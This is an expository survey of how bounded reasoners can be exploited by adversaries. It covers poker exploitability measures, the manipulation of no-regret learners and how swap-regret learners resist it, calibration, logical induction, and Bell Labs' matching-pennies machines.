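# Exploitability of bounded reasoners and the trade-off between scepticism and being deceived

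## What does it mean to exploit a reasoner?

A bounded reasoner is a person, animal or program that decides with limited information, computing power or memory, and usually with biases. Its limits matter most when it faces an adversary, an agent that gains when the reasoner errs and that chooses what the reasoner sees or which offers reach it. A swindler is an adversary in this sense, and so is an honest poker player deciding how much to bet. An adversary with a good model of the reasoner can repeatedly lead it into losses. The reasoner can protect itself by doubting more, but then it also rejects true claims and good offers. Game theory, learning theory, epistemology, psychology and economics each cover part of this trade-off.

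A bet in Damon Runyon's story "The Idyll of Miss Sarah Brown" (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2021) illustrates the core of what it means to exploit a reasoner. A father warns his son that some day a stranger will show him a new deck of cards, the seal unbroken, and offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear. The son must not take the bet, because he will get an ear full of cider. If he considered only what he knows about cards, he would expect to win. But a stranger who could not make the jack squirt cider would have no reason to offer the bet. Even if only one deck in a million hides such a device, the son can't apply those odds to this deck, because he didn't come across it at random.

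The son grows up to be a famous gambler, The Sky, and at least once forgets that the same reasoning applies to a person who accepts a bet. He offers to bet $100 that he can catch a live rat with his bare hands in the cellar of Mindy's restaurant, where he has planted a tame one. Mindy, who hardly ever bets, accepts, knowing that a dishwasher has already killed the tame rat.

In *Deceived while Rational* (2019), the economist Crawford connects the cider bet with the No Trade Theorem of Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey. According to the theorem, roughly, rational people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned privately have no reason to bet against one another. Crawford illustrates the theorem with a game that Brocas and colleagues used in experiments. The state is A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it is C, and Player 2 learns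 only whether it is A. Each then bets or passes. If both bet, they receive the payoffs below; otherwise, each gets 10.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

When player 2 learns "B or C", a bet seems to be worth 17.5 on average against a safe 10, but she should first work out when player 1 would accept. Player 1, on learning "A or B", can work out that player 2 will pass in state A, where betting pays her nothing. His bet would go through only in state B, where he gets 5, so he passes unless he knows that the state is C. Player 2's bet therefore goes through only in state C, where it pays her 5, so she should pass too, and nobody bets in any state. In experiments, half of the subjects bet anyway. This caution leaves both players worse off than if they could commit to betting before they learned anything. Player 1 would then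 average 16.7 and player 2 would average 11.7, compared with the 10 that each gets by passing.

Exploiting a reasoner means picking the situations it faces so as to profit from its mistakes. Most mistakes are not exploited in this way. Suppose a buyer judges ninety-nine kinds of goods correctly and overpays by $100 for the hundredth. If all hundred kinds come along equally often, he loses an average of $1 per purchase. A seller who discovers the weakness will offer him only the hundredth kind, and he will lose $100 per purchase. The buyer's judgement is equally good in both cases, but in the second the seller picks what he is offered. Random misjudgements also tend to cancel out, since some are too high and others too low, whereas an adversary can pick just those that favour him. The young Sky loses his whole bankroll betting that St. Louis is the biggest town in the world. He could have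 believed this for years without losing any money if nobody who knew better had bet against him.

The adversary may know something the reasoner doesn't. On his first visit to New York, The Sky bets $200 against $600 that he can throw a peanut from second base to home plate. Everybody knows that a peanut is too light for this, but nobody else knows that his has lead in it. In other cases both sides have the same information, but one has worked out more from it. Runyon's gamblers sit up all night making up bets for the next day, and some are purely card problems, such as the right odds against a player getting two aces back to back. Anyone can work out from the make-up of the deck that the chance is 1 in 221, but a person who hasn't done so may think odds of 100 to 1 are generous.

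A stable bias is enough to make a reasoner exploitable, provided the adversary knows about it. Crawford retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the defeated general Cao Cao must flee by either an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao has learned from military texts that a show of force hides weakness. His habit of suspicion leads him to take the fires for a bluff, so he chooses Huarong Road and rides into the ambush.

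### Measuring exploitability

Game theorists can put a number on such weaknesses in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy, in their sense, gives the probability of each available action in every situation that the player can tell apart. A best response to a strategy is the strategy that earns most against it. The value of the game is the average result that a player can guarantee by playing as well as possible, whatever the opponent does. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

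exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ)),

where v is the value of the game, b(σ) is the opponent's best response to σ, and u(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns on average against that response. Exploitability is zero when the strategy secures the value of the game against everybody. Strategies of this kind make up a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is zero because the two players are in the same position. If one player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, gaining 0.1 points a round on average. Constant rock would break even against this player and constant scissors would lose 0.1, so constant paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1.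 Knowing the long-run frequencies is enough to exploit the player, without predicting any single throw.

A rock-paper-scissors player who throws each option equally often has an exploitability of zero, because every reply wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. For the same reason, this player gains nothing on average, even against somebody who throws rock every time. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, uses nearly this example to show that a match between two players may reveal little about how exploitable they are. The equilibrium player and the rock-thrower break even on average, although anyone who switched to paper would beat the rock-thrower every round.

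The uniform player has to give up some safety to profit from other people's habits. Always playing paper earns 0.1 points a round against the rock-heavy player above, but loses one point a round to anyone who answers with scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which deals with programs that model their poker opponents, makes the general point that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

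Poker researchers have measured exploitability in full-size games. Johanson and colleagues were the first to do so for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with private cards and fixed bet sizes. The usual unit is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 by giving up the forced bets, and one who matches every bet regardless of the cards loses 1,163 to a best response. The least exploitable program they tested from the 2010 computer poker competition loses 135 to a best response. For comparison, a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

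Four years later came Cepheus, the near-perfect program that Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, describe. Its exploitability is 0.986, too little for seventy years of play at twelve hours a day to distinguish reliably from zero. They also ran older programs against it, which gives two measures of loss for each:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
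|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but was almost twice as exploitable. Cepheus is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses, whereas a best response is designed to do exactly that. Hyperborean 2009 lost about 23 times as much to a best response as it did to Cepheus.

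Safe play is more rewarding in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because many poker moves lose money even to an opponent who ignores other players' habits. In rock-paper-scissors, no throw is a mistake against someone who chooses each throw with equal probability. The poker program Cepheus won 225 a hand from the weakest fifth of people who had played at least 500 hands against it, and 87 a hand from the strongest fifth.

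In the no-limit version, players may bet any amount they have, and the gap between the two kinds of loss is much wider. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from the annual competition, where the top three had beaten one another by fewer than 24 units a hand. Their test opponent had full access to each program's strategy. It started with every two-card hand the program might hold, updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions, and chose the move that looked best one step ahead. This method is crude, and a true best response would win at least as much. It still showed that every competition program they tested could lose more than 3,180 units a hand, over four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

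The programs were vulnerable because they were bounded. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so their designers had them treat similar hands as identical and consider only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also examined a program that kept all hands distinct but allowed for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An opponent restricted to the same four actions could win at most 90 a hand from it. When the test opponent could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 a hand.

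Exploitability is an upper limit on losses, and an actual opponent may never get near it. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anybody without the complete strategy could win the full 135 from the best program of 2010. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that two players with equal exploitability may differ in how much training an opponent needs to beat them. Researchers still rely on the measure because scores against fixed opponents can reward a brittle player that has merely found those opponents' flaws, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

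### Influence, deception and loss

The always-calling player does far worse in no-limit poker. Lisý and Bowling calculate that, with stacks of 200 big blinds, the opponent's best response is to wait until all the cards are out and bet everything when its hand is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of the hands, and the opponent wins three quarters of those bets, so its profit is half of 200 × (3/4 − 1/4), or 50 big blinds a hand. The opponent makes this profit without lying to the caller or influencing it, since the caller calls whatever happens.

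Influence, deception and loss are therefore separate matters. An agent influences a reasoner by changing what it believes or does, as a good doctor does to the patient's benefit. An agent deceives someone by causing them to hold a false belief for the agent's own ends. The organisers of a surprise party do this, usually without harming the guest of honour. Kongming deceived his enemy with fires that truly marked the place of the ambush. Mindy took The Sky's $100 without doing anything to cause the false belief that cost him the bet. Exploitability measures only the loss, so a reasoner that nobody can persuade of anything may still be highly exploitable.

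### Two kinds of error

The player who folds every hand is at the other extreme from the caller. No bluff or trap can make this player lose more than the forced bets, which come to 750 units a hand. Against the worst possible opponent in no-limit poker, the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested would have lost less by folding every hand. But folding every hand would have multiplied the top programs' losses at least thirtyfold against the opponents they actually met.

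A reasoner facing claims or offers of mixed honesty can make two kinds of error: accepting a deceptive one (a missed deception) or refusing an honest one (a false rejection). Suppose a gambler hears 100 propositions, ten of them crooked. He falls for three of the crooked ones and turns down 18 of the 90 honest ones. If he becomes more careful, he might fall for only one crooked proposition but turn down 45 honest ones. He has moved his threshold, the amount of suspicion at which he refuses. Scepticism is a stricter threshold, and by itself it does not help him tell crooked propositions from honest ones.

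Psychologists call that ability discrimination and write it as d′ in signal detection theory. If he starts weighing the peanuts before he bets, he may miss just one deception while still turning down only 18 honest offers, which he could not have achieved by changing his threshold alone.

His results also depend on the base rate, the share of propositions that are crooked. Suppose he returns to his original threshold, with the same skill at spotting crooked propositions, and moves to a rougher bar where half of the hundred are crooked. He now falls for 15 crooked propositions and turns down 10 honest ones. How suspicious he should be depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs him.

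## Can any reasoner be safe from an opponent who can predict it?

Nobody can exploit a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses among the three options at random, with equal probability, even if they know that this is how the player chooses. But this player has to know the game in advance. Most reasoners must learn from experience which choices work best, and an adversary who understands how they learn may be able to predict their next choice. Learning theorists study what such a reasoner can still guarantee itself, usually assuming a worst case in which the opponent knows the reasoner's whole method and sets the payoffs.

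### Why a predictable learner fails

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes the standard model, which has n rounds. In each round, a learner picks one of k actions, receives its payoff, and then sees the payoff that every other action would have given. The learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned on the same sequence of payoffs. Theorists usually state regret as an average per round. A learner has "no regret" if this average shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs.

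No deterministic learner can achieve this. Such a learner's next choice follows entirely from the history of play, so an opponent who knows the method can compute the choice in advance. The opponent then gives a reward of 0 to the action the learner is about to take and 1 to all the others, so the learner scores nothing in any round. Over n rounds, the learner takes some action at most n/2 times, and always choosing that action would have scored at least n/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least half a point per round, however long the game lasts. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because it defeats any given method by using the method's own choices to construct a case where it fails.

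More memory or cleverer rules would not help the learner as long as the opponent can still compute its choice. One natural rule is to pick whichever action has earned the most so far. Hartline notes that this is the best possible rule when each round's payoffs come independently from the same distribution, but it earns zero against the opponent just described. So a method's good record in an environment that doesn't work against it is little evidence of how it will do against an adversary.

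Forecasters have the same problem. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number she uses. In the 1980s the statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed that no deterministic method stays calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple example of a bad sequence, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains whenever she says 30% and stays dry whenever she says 80%, so every number she uses differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 points. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts, but an adversary who can predict them could choose outcomes this way.

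Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can escape such an opponent by drawing her forecasts at random. Foster and Hart's version is simple enough to do by hand. For each percentage she uses, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more rainy days followed it than should have. Suppose five of the ten days on which she said 40% were rainy. That is one more than the expected four, so the tally is +1. If seven of the twenty days on which she said 50% were rainy, that tally is −3. For tomorrow she says 40% with probability 3/4 and 50% with probability 1/4, so that the two tallies cancel on average (3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3). Rain would make the 40% record worse or the 50% record better, depending on which forecast she drew, and a dry day would do the reverse. The two effects nearly balance whether or not it rains, and they balance more closely if she uses steps smaller than ten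 points.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs her past record and predicts nothing about tomorrow. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that someone who knows nothing about the weather can therefore be as well calibrated as an expert who knows the true process. A track record of good calibration thus doesn't show that an adviser knows anything.

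The method works only if the forecaster keeps the result of her draw hidden until the weather is settled. The opponent may know that she will say 40% with probability 3/4, but if it also knows which number she drew, it can send rain after every forecast below 50%, as before. Foster and Hart show that a deterministic forecaster can succeed even if her forecasts are public before the weather is settled, provided that she accepts a slightly weaker standard that pools neighbouring forecasts. If she alternates between 49% and 51%, the opponent can send rain after every forecast of 49% and never after 51%. She is then badly wrong about each number taken separately, but it rained on half of the days when she said "about 50%". People who would do the same thing at 49% as at 51% lose little by the change of standard.

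### What randomness buys

The best-known randomised learner uses a rule called exponential weights. It chooses action a with probability

(1 + ε)^(U_a/h) / Σ_b (1 + ε)^(U_b/h),

where U_a is the total that action a would have earned so far, h is the highest possible payoff in a round, and the sum runs over all the actions. The learning rate ε sets how strongly the learner reacts to past payoffs. With ε = 1 and h = 1, for instance, an action's weight doubles each time it pays 1. If one action has paid three times and the other once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the learner picks them with probabilities of 80% and 20%.

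A high learning rate lets the learner adapt quickly but also makes it easier for an adversary to throw it off. Hartline shows that with ε = √(ln k / n), the expected regret per round is at most

2h√(ln k / n).

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this limit comes to 0.017 points a round, while a deterministic learner's regret can be 0.5 or more. Over 100 rounds the limit is 0.17, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. With ten actions instead of two, the limit over 10,000 rounds rises only to 0.030. The limit is higher for a learner that sees only the payoff from its own choice, like a shopper who never learns what the other shops were like, because it must use some rounds to try out different actions. The best limit that Hartline cites for this learner is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), or 0.126 with ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

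Suppose the opponent now gives a reward of 1 point to whichever of two actions the learner is less likely to take. These rewards raise the weight of that action until the learner is about equally likely to take either. The learner then earns close to half a point per round, and so would either action alone.

The same example shows that low regret doesn't guarantee a high payoff. The opponent held the learner to half a point, and it could have set every payoff to 0, which would have left the learner with no points and no regret. Regret compares the learner with fixed actions on the sequence that occurred, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the opponent might have treated a different learner better.

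The randomness must also be real, and there must be enough of it. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) studied a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only safe way to play n rounds is to make n fair coin flips. A player who has only 90 flips for 100 rounds will lose at least 0.1 points a round on average to an opponent with unlimited computing power. This opponent lists every sequence of play that the 90 flips could produce and removes those that don't fit the play so far. In each round it guesses the move that most of the remaining sequences make next. Every wrong guess removes at least half of the list, so the opponent cannot keep guessing wrong for long.

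That list starts with 2^90 entries, more than a billion billion billion, which no actual opponent could work through. The player may therefore get by with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a few true coin flips into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. "Efficient" here means polynomial-time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Budinich and Fortnow prove that polynomial-time players can play almost safely with far fewer than n flips if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography rests on the assumption that they exist. If they don't, an efficient opponent can gain a noticeable advantage over a player who uses so few flips, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015).

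A learner can also lose the protection of randomness by drawing it only once. Hartline describes a method that gives each action a random head start and picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, including the head start. One draw before the first round is enough if the payoffs are fixed in advance, but the guarantee needs a fresh draw every round if the opponent reacts to what the learner does.

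### Low regret is not safety

In zero-sum games, a learner with no regret is safe in the long run, because its opponent cannot average more than the value of the game. But many encounters aren't zero-sum. A buyer and a seller can both gain from trade, for example, and a seller who knows how the buyer learns can still take much more than a fair share of the gains.

Theorists judge how much an opponent can exploit a learner against a benchmark called the Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is the most that one player, the leader, can earn on average by openly committing to a strategy, which may include chance, when the other player gives the best response to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that, under mild assumptions, a leader can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by repeating roughly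 the same strategy until the learner has adapted to it. Hartline calls a learner manipulable if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink to zero.

Many standard learners, including exponential weights, can be manipulated. They are "mean-based", meaning that they rarely take an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng and colleagues demonstrate the weakness with the game below. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.1 replaces a small number that they leave variable.

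| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives her 2. She can't get this outcome by committing openly to a strategy. If she commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays Down half the time or less, Right gives her an average of 0 at best, and Left always gives her 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

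Now suppose she plays 1,000 rounds against a learner that takes the action with the highest total so far. She plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned by then, and what the leader actually earned.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Leader's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
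| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

During the first half, Left earns the learner a little each round, so the learner settles on it. When the leader switches to Down, the learner starts losing a point a round but takes 50 rounds to use up Left's earlier gains. It then moves to Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the leader scores 2 in each. She averages 0.9 points a round in a game that is worth nothing to her under open commitment. The average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table gets smaller. Exponential weights would shift between actions more gradually, but over a long game the result is much the same.

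The learner has no regret. It earned 50 points from Left, lost them again, and then got nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450. But Middle would have earned the learner a point in each of the last 450 rounds. It didn't switch because Middle's total still included 500 points of losses from when the leader was playing Up. The leader didn't lie or conceal any payoffs, so the learner was misled only by the way it totalled past payoffs.

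It is less clear that the leader has harmed the learner. The learner ends with 0, the same as it would have averaged if the leader had openly committed to an even mix of Up and Down. A more alert learner would have collected the 450 points from Middle, but then the leader would have had no reason to play this way.

A buyer can be worse off. In Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, a seller offers one item in every round, and its worth to the buyer varies: 0.25 half of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The best that the seller can do with a fixed price is to average 0.25 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, she gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer uses a mean-based learner and keeps a separate record for each level of worth:

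- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by taking it, so he takes it to the end.
- When it is worth 0.5, he gained 0.5 a round while it was free and now loses 0.5 a round. His record stays positive until the very end, so he too keeps buying.
- When it is worth 0.25, he gained 0.25 a round and now loses 0.75. His record reaches zero after another 200 rounds, and he stops.

The seller earns 1 in each of rounds 601 to 800. From then on she sells half the time and earns another 200. Her total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would have earned. By offering more options and timing them carefully, she could get close to 600, the item's full value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several such buyers.

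Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying 1 for something worth 0.5. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. If he walked away whenever the price rose, he would also leave honest sellers whose prices rise temporarily, which is a false rejection. A rule never to bid more than the item is worth to him gives him some protection. The seller can then no longer take everything, but she can still beat the best fixed price by gradually lowering the minimum bid she accepts. In a worked example with the same values, she makes 350 this way.

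The question matters in practice because many companies let programs bid for them. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing behaved in ways consistent with no-regret learning. They also note that search engines don't usually publish how they set their minimum prices, so an advertiser may be learning against a seller who is adjusting to its past bids.

### Learners that resist manipulation

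Swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, shows what went wrong in the two-phase game. It is the total extra amount the learner could have earned by choosing the best single replacement for each action and using it in every round where it had played that action. In the 550 rounds where the learner played Left, no other single action would have done better. In the 450 rounds where it played Right, Middle would have earned 450 more. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 a round, even though its ordinary regret is 0.

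A learner whose average swap regret shrinks towards zero would not have stayed with Right. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect starts a new record when it switches to a new action. Because the leader is now playing Down, Middle would have gained a point in each round the learner spent on Right, and Middle's earlier losses don't count against it. The learner soon switches to Middle, and the leader then loses 2 a round.

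The general proof works on the same groups. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then Right must be close to a best response to the leader's mix of actions in the rounds when the learner played Right. The leader could have announced that mix and got much the same response, so she cannot have averaged noticeably more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. This holds for every group, so it holds for the whole game. Deng and colleagues add that a learner with only two actions is safe as soon as it has no ordinary regret, because the two kinds of regret then vanish together, which is why their example needs three actions.

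Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to build such learners. The learner runs one ordinary no-regret learner for each action and assigns it the rounds in which that action is played. It then sets its probabilities so that it follows each sub-learner exactly as often as it plays that sub-learner's action. Hartline gives a limit of 2h√(k ln k / n) on the swap regret per round. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 0.096, about three times the limit on ordinary regret, and the learner needs ten times as many rounds to bring it down to the same level.

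An opponent can easily exploit a learner with small swap regret for a long time if the learner is nearly indifferent between two actions. Hartline gives a game in which the learner does only slightly better by choosing Right over Left, while Left can be worth a full point to the leader. If the learner's advantage from Right is 0.01, it can play Left in every round with a swap regret of only 0.01 a round, while the leader earns 1 a round instead of the 0 she could get by open commitment.

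When players have private information, low swap regret is no longer enough to protect a learner from manipulation. When the item was worth 0.5 to the buyer above, he spent the last 600 rounds losing everything he had gained while it was free. He would have kept two thirds of those gains if he had stopped at round 800, as he did when the item was worth 0.25. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that also avoids this kind of regret, by comparing its results with what it would have done if the item had been worth less. Against this learner, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for games with private information or several moves. It defines profile swap regret and proves that a learner is safe from manipulation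 exactly when its average profile swap regret approaches zero.

These results limit what a leader can gain, but they don't make the learner hard to predict. A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find her best open commitment by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* gives an example in which the learner with the stronger guarantee makes this search much easier.

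The game in this 2023 paper has M actions. A learner with no swap regret limits the leader to the Stackelberg value, but the number of rounds she needs to reach that value grows only polynomially with M. Against a mean-based learner, it can grow exponentially.

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate simulator of the learner removes this obstacle in a large set of games, because the leader then needs a polynomial number of rounds instead of an exponential one. If she relies on predictions of the learner's payoffs that may be wrong, no method can in general guarantee her both nearly the Stackelberg value when the predictions are good and no regret when they are bad.

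Finding the best possible manipulation is harder still. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider a leader who knows all the payoffs and the exact rule of a mean-based learner. They prove that no efficient method can always bring her within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions, unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. The result holds even if the leader can randomise. The proof turns a hard puzzle into a game where the leader has to set up an action before she can profit from it. Some set-ups interfere with each other, so choosing the best compatible set amounts to solving the puzzle.

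This gives learners little protection in practice. The theorem is about the best manipulation in specially constructed games, but the two-phase plan above earns 0.9 a round with almost no calculation. In zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that near-optimal play against a no-regret learner is easy, because the leader only has to play the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. However, she gains little in these games, because her total gain above the value of the game cannot exceed the learner's total regret.

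Manipulation may also require a sacrifice from the manipulator. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026), a leader sets incentives using her estimate of a follower's private trait, which she infers from noisy observations of his actions. The follower can skew her estimate by acting against his immediate interest, up to a total budget C over T rounds. With the best learning method, the leader's total regret in the worst case grows in proportion to the larger of log T and C, as long as C is no more than T. Her worst-case average regret per round therefore approaches zero if C grows more slowly than T, but not if C grows in proportion to T. In one example, a little manipulation even helped the leader because it partly cancelled a bias in her method.

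### Safety against opponents with limited computing power

All these learners find out after each round what their choices were worth. A reasoner can also lose because it hasn't worked out what its own information implies, as when a gambler misjudges the odds against two aces in a row. Philosophers study this weakness using Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people can avoid Dutch books by making their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

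A bounded reasoner cannot be safe from every opponent, because it would have to know all the logical consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Somebody who hasn't calculated it might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require certainty one way or the other. A bookmaker who has calculated it can offer a bet they are certain to win.

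Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who thinks it 90% likely must buy or sell shares at 90 cents. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians checking proofs, reveals which statements are true. Traders study the prices and place orders every day. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. A reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

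"Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can be a logical inductor. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by buying or selling. Over time, it combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading.

A version of the rain-maker threatens this construction too. One example is the statement "My price in this market is below 50 cents." If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and traders profit by buying; if it is 60 cents, the statement is false and they profit by selling. No price is right, so a trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would always win. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring that orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then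 buy less and less as the price rises, and at some price in between the trader does neither. In effect, the traders see prices with only limited precision. The deterministic forecaster who pooled 49% and 51% escaped in a similar way.

This requirement has many consequences. A logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the statement that a far-off digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method can predict the digits. It also learns many patterns among true statements well before anybody has proved those statements, because otherwise a trader who had noticed such a pattern could keep making money from it.

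The reasoner is protected only from traders with limited computing power. Polynomial-time traders may think for longer each day, but a trader with more time could still exploit the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the definition also works with other limits, though a reasoner needs more computing time to be safe from stronger traders than from weaker ones. They call their program impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. The definition also allows any finite loss. A trader who takes a million dollars from the reasoner and then makes no further profit has not exploited it under this definition, and the theorem sets no useful limit on how long such losses might continue.

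## How well does modelling the victim work in experiments?

Learning theorists usually assume that the opponent knows the learner's exact method. Nobody knows exactly how a person chooses, so an adversary has to build a model from the person's past choices and try to predict the next ones. Experimenters have built such models since the 1950s, at first to predict people's choices and later to steer them.

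### Predicting choices that should be random

People who play matching pennies by making up their own sequence of heads and tails are easier to beat than those who flip a coin. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a paper on a physics experiment that relied on people's choices, notes that psychologists have long found that people are bad at producing random sequences. The project included a coin-matching game in which a program looked for habits such as usually choosing 1 after two 0s. The program needed very little memory, and its designers limited it to patterns of at most three choices.

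In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine from relays (electrically operated switches) to play this game against his colleagues. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues explain how it worked in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020). The machine tried to match the person's coin. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won each of the last two rounds and whether it had switched sides between them. For each situation it kept a count of how often repeating its last choice would have won, minus how often switching would have won. The count was limited to between −3 and 3, so old rounds soon stopped mattering.

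The machine's last two results in a situation determined how likely it was to follow the count. If it had won both times, it followed the count. If it had won once, it followed the count with probability 3/4, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random. The last rule limited what a person could gain by working out how the machine played, because a machine that started to lose soon became unpredictable.

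*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. A machine choosing at random would have won about 4,900, with roughly one chance in a thousand of winning more than 5,050. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, Hagelbarger's machine gained about 0.065 points a round. The people who played it were at least that exploitable on average, since a best response to their play would have won at least as much.

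Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine at the same laboratory, with about half as many relays. It used only what the person had done the last two times the same situation arose. Suppose a person has just lost, switched sides and lost again. If he switched once more on both previous occasions, the machine predicts that he will switch now. If he switched on only one of them, it chooses at random. In a memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to John von Neumann's. A boy in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins at this game by working out how each opponent thinks, whereas von Neumann's solution is to play at random.

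An umpire machine then connected the two inventions for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both machines in software, and Shannon's again won, taking all ten 200-round matches by an average of 113 to 87. They also wrote a program that searches the whole match for earlier stretches resembling the latest rounds, and it beat Shannon's machine by 114 to 86. Shannon's machine looks for patterns in other players' choices, but its own choices also follow patterns, which an opponent with a longer memory can find.

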